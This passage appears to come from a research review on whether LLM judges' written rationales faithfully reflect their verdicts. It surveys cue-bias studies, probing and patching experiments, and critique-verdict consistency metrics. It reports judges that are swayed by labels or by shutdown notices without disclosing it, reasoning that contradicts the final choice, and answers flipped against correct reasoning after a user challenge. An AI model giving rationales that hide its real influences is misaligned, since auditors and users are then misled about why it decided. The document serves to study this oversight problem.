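Small shifts are weak evidence either way about whether a cue affected the verdicts. If 10 of 100 verdicts changed at random, the net shift would typically be about three points from zero. Verdicts shifted by between −6 and 4 points with the gender labels, which no judge mentioned. That is roughly what we would expect if the labels had no effect. The 30-point shifts are well outside that range.

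### Reasons written after the verdict

Both studies prompt the judge for a record with two fields, the selected response and then the reason, so they test explanations given after the verdict. Such explanations can still be accurate, but the results can't show whether a critique written before the verdict would mention the label. It might, or the label might affect the verdict through the critique by making the judge look harder for faults in the 1950 answer. Reversing the two fields would be an easy way to find out.

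Another problem is that the studies count mentions in every rationale, whether or not the label affected the verdict. A rate of zero still holds for the changed verdicts, because no rationale mentions the date at all. But a high overall rate doesn't establish a high rate for the changed verdicts. Qwen3-235B wrote 200 rationales for the ELI5 dates, of which about 114 mentioned a date. If exactly 32 pairs changed verdict, those pairs account for 64 rationales and the remaining pairs for 136. The 114 rationales that mentioned a date could include all 64 or none of them, so the judge's disclosure rate for the changed verdicts could be anything from 0% to 100%.

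For the same reason, an acknowledgment rate of 100% is the wrong target. If a date had no influence on a verdict, a faithful rationale need not mention it. A judge swayed by the date on 30 pairs out of 100 might disclose that influence every time and still have a low acknowledgment rate.

Identifying mentions is error-prone. The checker in Zaman and Srivastava's hint experiments detected only 31% of them, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* doesn't explain how it did so.

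Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a stricter count in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, and varied one feature of the application at a time. They looked for mentions only where the decision flipped. Repeating the feature from the application didn't count as a mention, but citing it in the justification did, even to say that it was not a factor. They called a feature a hidden bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

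In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable when it rejected one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other. A reader would see a sensible discussion of debt in both cases.

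However, models did sometimes mention what influenced them. Among the combinations of model and feature in the results that did not qualify as hidden biases, 83% were excluded because the model cited the feature too often. Models commonly leave some influences unmentioned but not others, so we can infer little about one kind of label from a figure for another.

### Adding labels and swapping them

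Tapwal and colleagues set a broader standard, which they call cue invariance. With the texts held fixed, a change of label should alter neither the judge's verdicts nor the measurable properties of its explanations. Five small open models compared summaries under five conditions:

- no labels
- true labels, which present one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older extraction software
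- the same labels swapped
- placebo labels, meaning credible-looking badges that carry no information
- swapped labels, followed by a correction once the judge has answered

Most of the experiments used two paraphrases written by the same language model, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred Summary 1 with the basic prompt, which again puts the verdict before the explanation.

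| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels had a very large effect on the verdicts, but it mostly didn't matter which summary had which label. Mistral-7B picked Summary 1 every time, both before and after the labels were swapped, so it wasn't simply preferring the summary with the language-model label. Only Gemma and Llama changed their choices after the swap, by a net 20 and 10 points respectively.

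Only swapping the labels will miss any influence that comes from having labels in the prompt at all. By the net measure in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Mistral and Zephyr would score a verdict shift of zero, although adding the labels had changed at least 45% of their verdicts. It is also harder to say what a faithful rationale should disclose when the presence of labels changes the verdict, because "this summary came from a language model" would be the wrong explanation.

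When the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the judges revised between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Mistral revised 76%, even though its totals had been identical with true and swapped labels when it saw the labels from the start. The judges were probably responding to being corrected as much as to the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanations judges gave with and without labels when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector and computed (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for opposite ones. They report values of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. If a label changes the stated reasons but not the decision, at least one set of reasons is probably incomplete.

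The 0.75 figure is doubtful because it implies a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be remarkably low for two short explanations of the same choice between the same summaries. The researchers also define a second measure, the share of explanations that change by more than a set amount, and the figures would make more sense as values of that measure. The researchers don't report how much explanations change after a neutral edit to the prompt, such as a reworded instruction, so we can't tell how much of the rewriting the labels caused.

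Another measure scores how closely an explanation's wording resembles a description of the favoured label. When verdicts were unchanged, the score was around 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. So most judges rewrote their explanations without adopting the label's language, which would make the label's influence hard to spot by reading them.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

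A cue can also concern the evaluation as a whole. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added a notice that has no bearing on whether a given response is safe: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

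DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the largest effect on the safety benchmarks when it judged borderline-harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. It labeled 33.1% of the responses unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the notice about deployment. The researchers had expected the notice to make judges stricter, since approving a bad model would then do more damage.

Across two safety benchmarks, the share of responses called unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and notice. But it fell in only 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, notice and type of response, while it rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The study also lacks a control notice of similar length about something unimportant. *Jagged Judges* found that even a random string can change verdicts, so some of the leniency may come from adding any official-sounding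 text.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill writes a chain of thought before its verdict, so this experiment avoids the ordering problem. Gupta and colleagues searched those chains for terms such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments made under the three notices, though the sample sizes in their detailed results add up to 3,460. Taken at face value, this result means the judge never mentioned the notice that was affecting it, even before reaching its verdict.

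The search found no matches in thousands of chains, which is surprising because its terms include "consequence", "production" and "permanently", words that a judge might easily use about instructions for making drugs or explosives. The search may have missed some of the text, and a keyword search can also overlook paraphrases. The result is suggestive, but it would be unwise to rely much on it until someone reads a sample of the chains from judgments where the verdict changed.

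### Newer judges

Most of these judges are old by December 2026 standards, and some of the best-known cues sway newer judges much less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The researchers counted a cue as a bias only if they could be confident that it changed verdicts more often than identical reruns did, by more than 5 in 100.

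By this standard, none of the five was biased by a claim that most people preferred the worse response, or by a famous model's name attached to it. The instructions told the judges to ignore the names, which makes this an easier test than the earlier ones. Judges still changed verdicts when the researchers rewrote a response in an emotional tone or added an invented citation to the better response.

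The same study gives weak evidence that writing an explanation may protect against some cues. It included models that return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the five judges. The claimed majority changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for these two, but only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. The models also differ in their training and in how they receive the question, so Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the missing explanation caused the difference.

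A judge that ignores all of these cues can still give unfaithful reasons, because each test rules out one hidden influence and nobody has a complete list of influences to test. The notebook judge, for example, might be unaffected by dates, experts and majorities but still choose by layout.

Labels saying who produced something also still sway recent models in some settings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rate sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. On average, the models rated a set 0.43 points higher when told it was their own selection than when told it was another language model's. The set's true source made no significant difference. GPT-5.5 marked down sets labeled as another model's, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked up sets labeled as its own. The judges also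 wrote justifications, but these results concern the scores.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, searched the rationales of recent judges for mentions of an irrelevant cue and found many. They took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles and citation marks to one of them. On questions from HotpotQA, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9%. In the sets of rationales they audited, every rationale that accompanied such a preference contained a word about sources or citations. The judges had to name the winner before giving a reason, so explaining a verdict afterwards doesn't by itself stop a judge from mentioning the cue.

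The difference may come from the type of cue. A citation is part of the response and looks like a merit, so a judge can praise the answer as verifiable. A label dating a story to 1950 gives the judge nothing comparable to praise or criticise. If so, rationales will tend to mention the influences that sound like good reasons and omit the others, which are the ones an auditor most needs to know about.

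Even in this study, a mention is weak evidence that the cue decided the verdict. GPT-5.5 mentioned sources or citations in 96.5% of the HotpotQA rationales where it declared a tie, so it evidently detected the citations whether or not they affected its verdict. DeepSeek V4-Flash's rationales are more informative, because all of them mentioned sources or citations when the cited answer won, but only 15.6% did when the model declared a tie.

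## Is the verdict settled inside the model before the critique is written?

If a judge chooses a response before it writes anything, its critique may only defend that choice. Truncation tests check for this by forcing an early verdict. Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and the next token. A language model has a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, and the last layer's list determines the next token.

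### Reading activations and replacing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one for the notebook judge, a researcher would record the activations at a fixed point in the text for several hundred pairs of responses and note which response the judge chose. The researcher would then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the choice. If the probe also predicts the choice on new pairs, the activations at that point contain information about the coming verdict.

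That information isn't necessarily a decision. The activations also represent the two responses, so if the judge usually prefers the longer one, a probe could predict the verdict from length alone.

Activation patching tests whether activations affect the output. The researcher runs the judge on the notebook pair, runs it again with the responses swapped, copies the activations at one layer from the second run into the first, and runs the remaining layers. If the verdict changes, the copied activations were enough to change it. Steering, a related method, adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations instead of replacing them.

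### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, probed 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks of paired responses and intervened on the activations of 41 of them. They distinguish three claims: that the activations contain certain information, which a probe can show; that changing the activations can change the verdict, which patching can show; and that the judge used that information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two claims but leave the third open.

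For the patching, they took 8 to 12 pairs per judge and, at ten depths in the network, copied in activations from a run with the responses swapped. The shallowest depth at which this changed the verdict on most pairs was a median of 58% of the way through the layers. They also tried to read the verdict directly by applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations, which first worked at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at a shallower layer than the one where it became readable. The middle layers apparently hold the information that later layers need for the verdict, but in a form that the output layer can't yet decode.

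However, depth in the network is different from time. The model runs through all these layers to compute a single token, so a verdict could form at 0.58 of the depth whether or not the judge had already written a critique.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges seem to have given their verdicts without writing anything. The method takes each verdict from the model's scores for the possible verdict tokens at one "decision position", and includes no step for writing a critique. An appendix table lists "CoT pre-commit" at about 0.80, which might mean that judges settled about four in five verdicts before writing a chain of thought, but Mukherjee and Sitaram don't explain the figure. The main results therefore describe how a judge reaches a verdict without a rationale, and can't show whether writing one would have changed the verdict.

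Other internal studies of judges have the same limitation. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that ratings and yes-or-no verdicts share components in the middle and later layers of five open models, but they read the rating at the end of the prompt. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, steered judges into biased scores on clean inputs and back to normal scores on biased inputs. Their default prompt asked for no reasoning, and they don't claim that the bias normally arises the way steering produces it.

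### Why a probe can beat the judge's own verdict

The most striking result in *Opening LLM Judges* comes from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark, where the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, after averaging over both orders of the responses, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

The probes had an advantage over the judges because Mukherjee and Sitaram trained them on human labels from this benchmark, where choosing the shorter response is right 79.9% of the time. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the judges encoded the right answer internally and gave the wrong one. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes' agreement fell to 68.6%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%, so the activations contained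 some information about quality beyond those features.

A probe can use that information better than the judge does because it learns its own weighting. The notebook judge's activations might encode both A's multiplication error and B's neat list. If the judge gives layout too much weight, it will choose the neater response even when that response is wrong. A probe trained on human labels can learn to rely on the arithmetic instead.

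The probes' advantage depends on the benchmark. Across all eight benchmarks, the probes were on average 11.7 points more accurate than the raw verdicts, but they were only one or two points more accurate on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts which response people preferred. The probes had no advantage on two further tasks, in which judges scored single responses against a rubric.

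To find out when a judge settles its verdict, researchers need to train a probe on the judge's own later verdicts. A probe trained on human labels shows what verdict someone could extract from the activations, which may differ from the verdict the judge will give.

### Predicting which verdicts will reverse

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes on a judge's own behaviour. They tested whether the judge's activations during one evaluation could predict that it would prefer the other response if the order were swapped. Across four small judges and 534 pairs from JudgeBench, swapping the order reversed between 31% and 50% of the verdicts. On a subset of 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping it changed 19 to 47, so the reversals weren't random variation.

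The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that reverses than to a randomly chosen pair that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the verdict tokens, its choice and the response lengths. Without retraining, the probes reached 0.69 to 0.85 on a second benchmark, MT-Bench.

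Shaik and colleagues recorded these "pre-verdict" activations just before the verdict token. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, then a confidence score, then the verdict, so the reasoning was already in the context by then. The result therefore doesn't show that the verdict was settled before the judge wrote its reasoning.

They also caution that predicting reversals from the activations doesn't establish that the model uses the same information to reach its verdict. For example, a probe may detect that two responses are close in quality, which makes a reversal more likely even if the model never computes how sensitive its verdict is to their order. An auditor can still use the activations to find some unreliable verdicts that the judge's stated confidence doesn't reveal.

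### What the verdict token can show

In *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of fact-checking, Xu (2026) asked judges to label claims as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or lacking evidence. Judges often chose "supported" or "refuted" when the dataset's label was "conflicting", so Xu looked at the moment when the judge gives its verdict to see whether "conflicting" had been a close second choice.

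The test used gpt-oss-120b, which had to write its reasoning before the verdict. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict it gave was 1.000, and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where it wrongly chose a side when the evidence conflicted, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu concludes that the verdict is already settled in the model's written reasoning and that the verdict token only transcribes it.

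But a predictable verdict token at the end of the reasoning doesn't show when the verdict was settled. The token would be just as predictable if the verdict had been settled before the judge began writing and the reasoning had been generated to match.

Another of Xu's measurements suggests that the verdict was often still undecided earlier in the response. Two providers ran the same model on the same prompts, always taking the most probable token, and the verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases. Small numerical differences between the two systems could hardly change a token with a probability above 0.9999, so the runs probably diverged earlier, perhaps in the reasoning itself. But the differences could also come from how each provider configured the model.

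*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) gives more direct evidence that writing can change a verdict. It compared verdicts forced before the judge wrote any text with verdicts the judge reached after writing. It pooled 924 cases, each a pair of responses shown in both orders, in which a small Qwen3 judge would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. In 827 of these cases, the judge chose whichever response came first, in both orders, when forced to give its verdict before writing.

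In 405 of the 924 cases, the forced verdict reversed when the order was swapped, but the written one did not. In each of these cases, the two verdicts must disagree in exactly one of the two orders, and in that order the judge ended with a verdict it would not have given at the start. Writing made these verdicts more consistent, but accuracy was close to chance with either method. The activations may also have held a leaning that the forced answer did not express.

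When judges opened with a verdict, they rarely changed it. Across four judges, the reasoning that followed ended in favor of the other response in 0% to 5.5% of cases.

### How an early leaning and a decisive critique can coexist

A judge can lean towards one answer before it writes its critique, even if its final verdict only restates what the critique implies. The layout-biased notebook judge leans towards B before it writes anything, but once it has written that A gets the multiplication wrong, B is almost certain to win.

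Suppose a judge's initial leaning towards response B leads it to write a critique favouring B in 80% of runs, and its verdict matches the critique in 99% of runs. A probe applied before the first word of the critique could predict the verdict fairly well, and the verdict token would have a probability near 1 once the critique was written.

A judge whose verdict was fully settled before it wrote the critique would produce the same measurements as one whose verdict still depended on the critique. In both cases, the verdict would be predictable in advance and almost certain at the end, and the critique would agree with it. The two judges would behave differently only if someone replaced the critique.

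### The experiment that would decide it

To separate them, a researcher would combine a probe with a substitution:

1. Record the judge's activations at the last token before the critique, and train a probe to predict the judge's own verdict.
2. On new pairs, select those for which the probe makes a confident prediction.
3. Replace the critique with one that argues for the other response, and let the judge give its verdict.

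If the verdict still matches the probe's prediction, the early leaning outweighs the critique, but if it matches the new critique, the critique overrode the leaning. The researcher would also need the usual paraphrase and deletion controls. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the responses' length and layout would help show whether the probe detects a leaning or just features of the responses.

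As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment on a judge or a trained reward model. Yuan and colleagues replayed a reward model's internal vectors, which resembles the substitution step, but they did not first probe for an early verdict.

The nearest equivalent is in question answering. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They probed for the final answer just before the reasoning began. Separately, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses per model and task with either an ellipsis or a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the same measure as AUROC.

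| Task | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed (%) | Answers changed by opposite reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.000 | 6 | 78 |
| Social acceptability | 0.998 | 0 | 14 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.961 | 10 | 42 |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 10 | 36 |

On the anachronism and social questions, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, and the model hardly needed its reasoning. But replacing that reasoning with reasoning for the opposite answer changed most answers about anachronisms and few about social acceptability. So an answer that can be predicted early may be easy or hard to change, depending on the task. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning they remain open to revision. They report the probe and substitution results separately, so we can't tell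 whether the answers with the strongest early signal were the hardest to change.

They also steered the models towards the opposite answer. Some models then invented facts to support it, and one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct facts but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

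These results may not carry over to judges that write a long chain of thought. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed answers no more than a random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out most of their answer in the chain of thought.

A verdict may be predictable before the reasons for it are. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed models that choose whether to act or abstain, and found that their internal signals matched the stated reasons best after the reasoning, with no comparable match before it. This suggests the models constructed their reasons while writing. If judges do the same, the notebook judge could favor B from the start and find the multiplication error only after it began writing.

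## Does the verdict follow from what the critique says?

Probing a judge or replacing its critique requires control over how it runs. A simpler check needs only the text the judge has already written. One can hide the verdict, infer it from the critique, and compare the inferred verdict with the actual one. If the notebook judge writes "A gets 12 × 3.40 wrong, so its total is wrong. B's total is right", the critique implies B, so a verdict of A would be a mismatch.

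### Inferring the verdict from the rationale

*PRIMEAPE* uses an inference model for this task. The model estimates how likely the rationale is to imply each of three statements: Response A is better, Response B is better, and the two are equally good. The most probable statement counts as the implied verdict. Self-consistency is the share of rationales whose implied verdict matches the judge's own, calculated separately for verdicts of A, B and tie and then averaged.

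Across twelve judges, self-consistency ranged from 60.1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are probably too low, because the inference model infers the wrong verdict from some rationales. When people explained their own preferences, self-consistency was only 82.7%, although their reasons presumably supported their choices. The model was so unreliable in Yoruba that the researchers left that language out. It inferred a preference for Response A from all 13 human rationales that called Response B the best in every respect.

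A rationale that begins "Response B is better because" reveals its verdict immediately. The researchers therefore repeated the test after deleting every sentence with a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally". Among the rationales with enough text left, self-consistency fell from 70.7% to 64.3%. The deletion altered only 28.3% of all rationales, so the drop among those must have been much larger. Some of the drop occurred because the deleted sentences also contained reasons. For example, one of Gemini's rationales lost its opening sentence and kept only a criticism of Response A. The inference model then gave all three statements a probability near zero, and the method recorded a verdict for A because its probability was slightly higher than the others.

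Zhang and colleagues measure consistency by giving a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and asking it whether the critique supports the verdict. Including the verdict may make it easier to read support into an ambiguous critique. They also instruct the model to count a critique as inconsistent if it is too vague to justify the verdict, so a judge can score low because its critiques are vague rather than because they contradict its verdicts.

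### When the text favours one response and the verdict picks the other

A trained reward model can outright contradict its own reasoning. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare answers to questions about images. During training, they frequently saw it favour one answer in its reasoning and then choose the other. They attribute this to a reward that depends only on the result. If the reasoning favours A but the model chooses B, and B is correct, the model still earns the full reward, so nothing discourages the contradiction.

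Studies of models that answer questions about images support this explanation. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO training made answers more accurate but less consistent with the reasoning before them. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), training that rewarded only outcomes raised accuracy from 51% to 54%, while a measure of reliable reasoning peaked at 51.2% early in training and then fell to 47.4%.

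An answer can be correct even when the reasoning doesn't support it. *CORA* (2026) used GPT-5 to sort a model's responses by whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning supported it. The reasoning didn't support the answer in 8.8% of responses, even though the model's training had included an extra reward for consistency. About two-thirds of those responses had the right answer, compared with 79% of the consistent ones. If a reward model behaves this way, many of the verdicts that its critiques don't support will still be correct, but those critiques will mislead anyone who reads them as explanations.

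Mismatches between a critique and its verdict can still help to find errors. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a model that reasons about which of two images people would prefer. A second model, the "listener", reads that reasoning and scores the images itself. The first model's choices were less accurate when the two models' scores were further apart.

### Sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer

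Sometimes a model reasons correctly but gives a different answer from the one its reasoning reached. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times, with doubts, appeals to experts or suggestions of a wrong answer. One of these models, Qwen3-32B, also read every chain of thought, without seeing the question or the correct answer, and reported which answer the chain reached.

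In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When challenged with "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again and concluded in its chain of thought that the answer was C, but then told the user that the answer was D.

The table covers questions that Qwen3-32B first answered correctly and later got wrong. It shows how often the reasoning still reached the right answer when the model first gave a wrong one. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

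| Question set | Thinking mode | Questions where the answer became wrong | Reasoning still reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 67 | 34 (50.7%) |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 179 | 23 (12.8%) |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 40 | 20 (50.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 (14.6%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that thinking mode creates the gap between reasoning and answer, but the counts suggest a weaker effect than the percentages do. With thinking on, wrong answers despite sound reasoning increased by only 11 on the first set and 8 on the second. Their share of all errors rose mainly because thinking prevented most of the other errors, in which the reasoning was also flawed. Those fell from 156 to 33 on the first set and from 70 to 20 on the second.

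The classification of the reasoning seems fairly reliable. When GPT-4o reread 100 chains that had reached the right answer before a wrong one, it extracted the same answer from 86, found no clear conclusion in 13, and extracted a different answer from one.

To locate the failure, the researchers looked at the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning. The right letter was the most probable in 84% of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. They think something then overrides it, particularly when the user has suggested a wrong letter. Chance may explain part of this if the model samples its answers, since a letter with probability 0.82 will sometimes not be chosen.

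On grade-school maths problems, the reasoning was still right in only 32% of the 25 cases where the answer became wrong. Li and colleagues point out that the answer to such a problem is the last step of the working, which leaves little room for the two to differ. By the same logic, a judge that weighs several criteria may have more room to depart from its critique than one that only checks a sum. However, judges don't usually face repeated challenges, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary verdicts depart from sound reasoning.

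### Scoring support by the worst case

Critiques often mention several criteria and leave others out, so it may be unclear which verdict they support. To address this, Sun and colleagues include a decision-support score as one of three scores in DECERT, their method for training judges. It measures whether a verdict would still follow if everything the critique leaves open counted against that verdict.

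Each criterion k has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison on each criterion is a number from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), with 0 for a tie. The critique's verified claims confine that number to an interval from L to U. If the critique establishes that A is better, the interval is the single point 1. If it establishes nothing about a criterion, the interval is the full range from −1 to 1. With v = 1 for a verdict of A and v = −1 for B, the score is calculated as follows:

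- worst-case margin = v × sum of w(L + U)/2 − sum of w(U − L)/2
- decision support = (1 + worst-case margin)/2

The first sum uses the midpoint of each interval, and the second subtracts a penalty for the interval's width. If the margin is positive, the verdict follows however the open questions are answered.

Suppose a judge compares two pieces of code, A and B, and chooses A. Its critique establishes that A is more correct, that both follow the instructions equally well, and that B is clearer. It doesn't mention completeness. The weights below are the ones DECERT uses for code and science questions.

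| Criterion | Weight | What the critique establishes | Interval | Worst case for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.40 | A is better | 1 to 1 | +0.40 |
| Instructions | 0.25 | Tie | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.20 | Nothing | −1 to 1 | −0.20 |
| Clarity | 0.15 | B is better | −1 to −1 | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | +0.05 |

The margin is 0.05, so the critique barely supports the verdict, and the decision-support score is 0.525. If the claim about correctness fails verification, the interval for correctness widens to the full range and its worst case becomes −0.40. The margin then drops to −0.75 and the score to 0.125. The remaining claims guarantee neither choice, since the worst case for B is also negative, at −0.45.

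The result also depends on the weights. For general questions, DECERT weights correctness at 0.30, instructions at 0.30, completeness at 0.25 and clarity at 0.15. With these weights, the same critique has a margin of −0.10 and no longer supports A. DECERT's instructions to the judge include the criteria and their importance. If a judge never received these weights, a low score may only mean that the judge weighs the criteria differently.

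The worst-case score penalizes a critique for each criterion it omits, even when one flaw is enough to decide the verdict. The notebook critique, for example, shows that B is more correct but doesn't address the other three criteria. Under the code and science weights, its margin for B is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, although most readers would consider the wrong total decisive.

Sun and colleagues tested the score by editing 2,000 judgments and counting how often the score fell by more than 0.05. It fell that much after 95.5% of the edits that reversed the verdict but left the rationale alone, 47.8% of those that removed passages supporting the verdict, and 19.5% of those that replaced the evidence with made-up evidence but kept the conclusions.

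That last figure is surprising, because the score is supposed to use only verified claims. In practice, it seems to measure mainly whether the verdict matches the critique's stated conclusions. In one of their examples, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while Response B divided where it should have multiplied and gave about five minutes. One rationale chose A but called B's five minutes factually correct. It received a decision-support score of 1.0, the same as a rationale that identified the error. DECERT uses a separate score to catch false claims.

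### Critiques are more consistent when they come too late to matter

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an explanation can be consistent with a verdict without causing it. They had two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, check responses to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. In one version the judge explained its verdict before giving it, and in the other it gave the verdict first. They tested each combination of two judges, two policies and two subjects, for a total of eight settings.

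In seven of the eight, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before it, although they came too late to influence it. The judge could see its verdict as it wrote the critique and could choose reasons to fit. So if an auditor finds that a judge's critiques nearly always support its verdicts, that is not evidence that the critiques produced them, because a judge that only justifies decisions it has already made can score at least as well.

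Putting the verdict first did not generally make the verdicts less accurate either. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models. In five of the eight settings, verdict first was more accurate than both critique first and verdict alone. Compared with critique first, it led judges to credit more of the responses that deserved it but also more of those that didn't, so part of the change was a shift towards leniency.

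They also trained small policies with each arrangement and graded the results with a stronger model. Putting the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, including ties. It was best in all eight comparisons with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but in only four of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. In one comparison with Qwen2.5-3B, policies scored 0.302 on held-out science questions with the critique first and 0.346 with the verdict first. With GPT-OSS-20B, many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

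The researchers suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique anchors the verdict that follows. If so, the critiques written first made the verdicts worse, even though they were less consistent with the verdicts than critiques written afterward. A judge's critiques could therefore have more causal influence on its verdicts but a lower consistency score.

Anchoring doesn't explain everything, though. If it did, a judge that gives only a verdict should do about as well as one that gives the verdict first, since neither has a critique to mislead it when it decides. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the verdict-first policies scored higher than the verdict-only ones in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. Asking for an explanation may change the verdict even before the judge writes one, or some of these small differences may be noise.

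The advantage was also weak in a check that used a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge of the same size. Verdict first beat critique first on three of four tests, by at most 0.009, and lost on the fourth by 0.035.

### Consistent reasons for verdicts that people reject

A critique that is consistent with its verdict is also weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *PRIMEAPE*, 65.8% of rationales for verdicts that disagreed with the human label still implied the judge's verdict, whether the judge assessed all five criteria in one call or each in a separate call. For verdicts that agreed with the human label, the share was 77.1% with one call and 75.7% with separate calls. With explicit preference words deleted, 59.0% of the rationales for verdicts that disagreed with the human label still implied the judge's choice.

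Some of the remaining third are not mismatches, since the inference model makes mistakes, and human readers recovered the judge's verdict from rejected cases more often than the model did. Some rejected verdicts may also be right. Each label came from one annotator and was reviewed by a colleague or the project lead, and some criteria, such as which response sounds more natural, are matters of taste.

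These rates imply that discarding inconsistent judgments would do little to remove bad ones. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 600 agree with people and 400 don't. If 77.1% of the first group and 65.8% of the second pass the consistency check, 463 good verdicts and 263 bad ones remain. The share that people agree with rises only from 60% to about 64%, and the developer loses more than a quarter of the data, including 137 good verdicts.

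### What a mismatch proves and what a match leaves open

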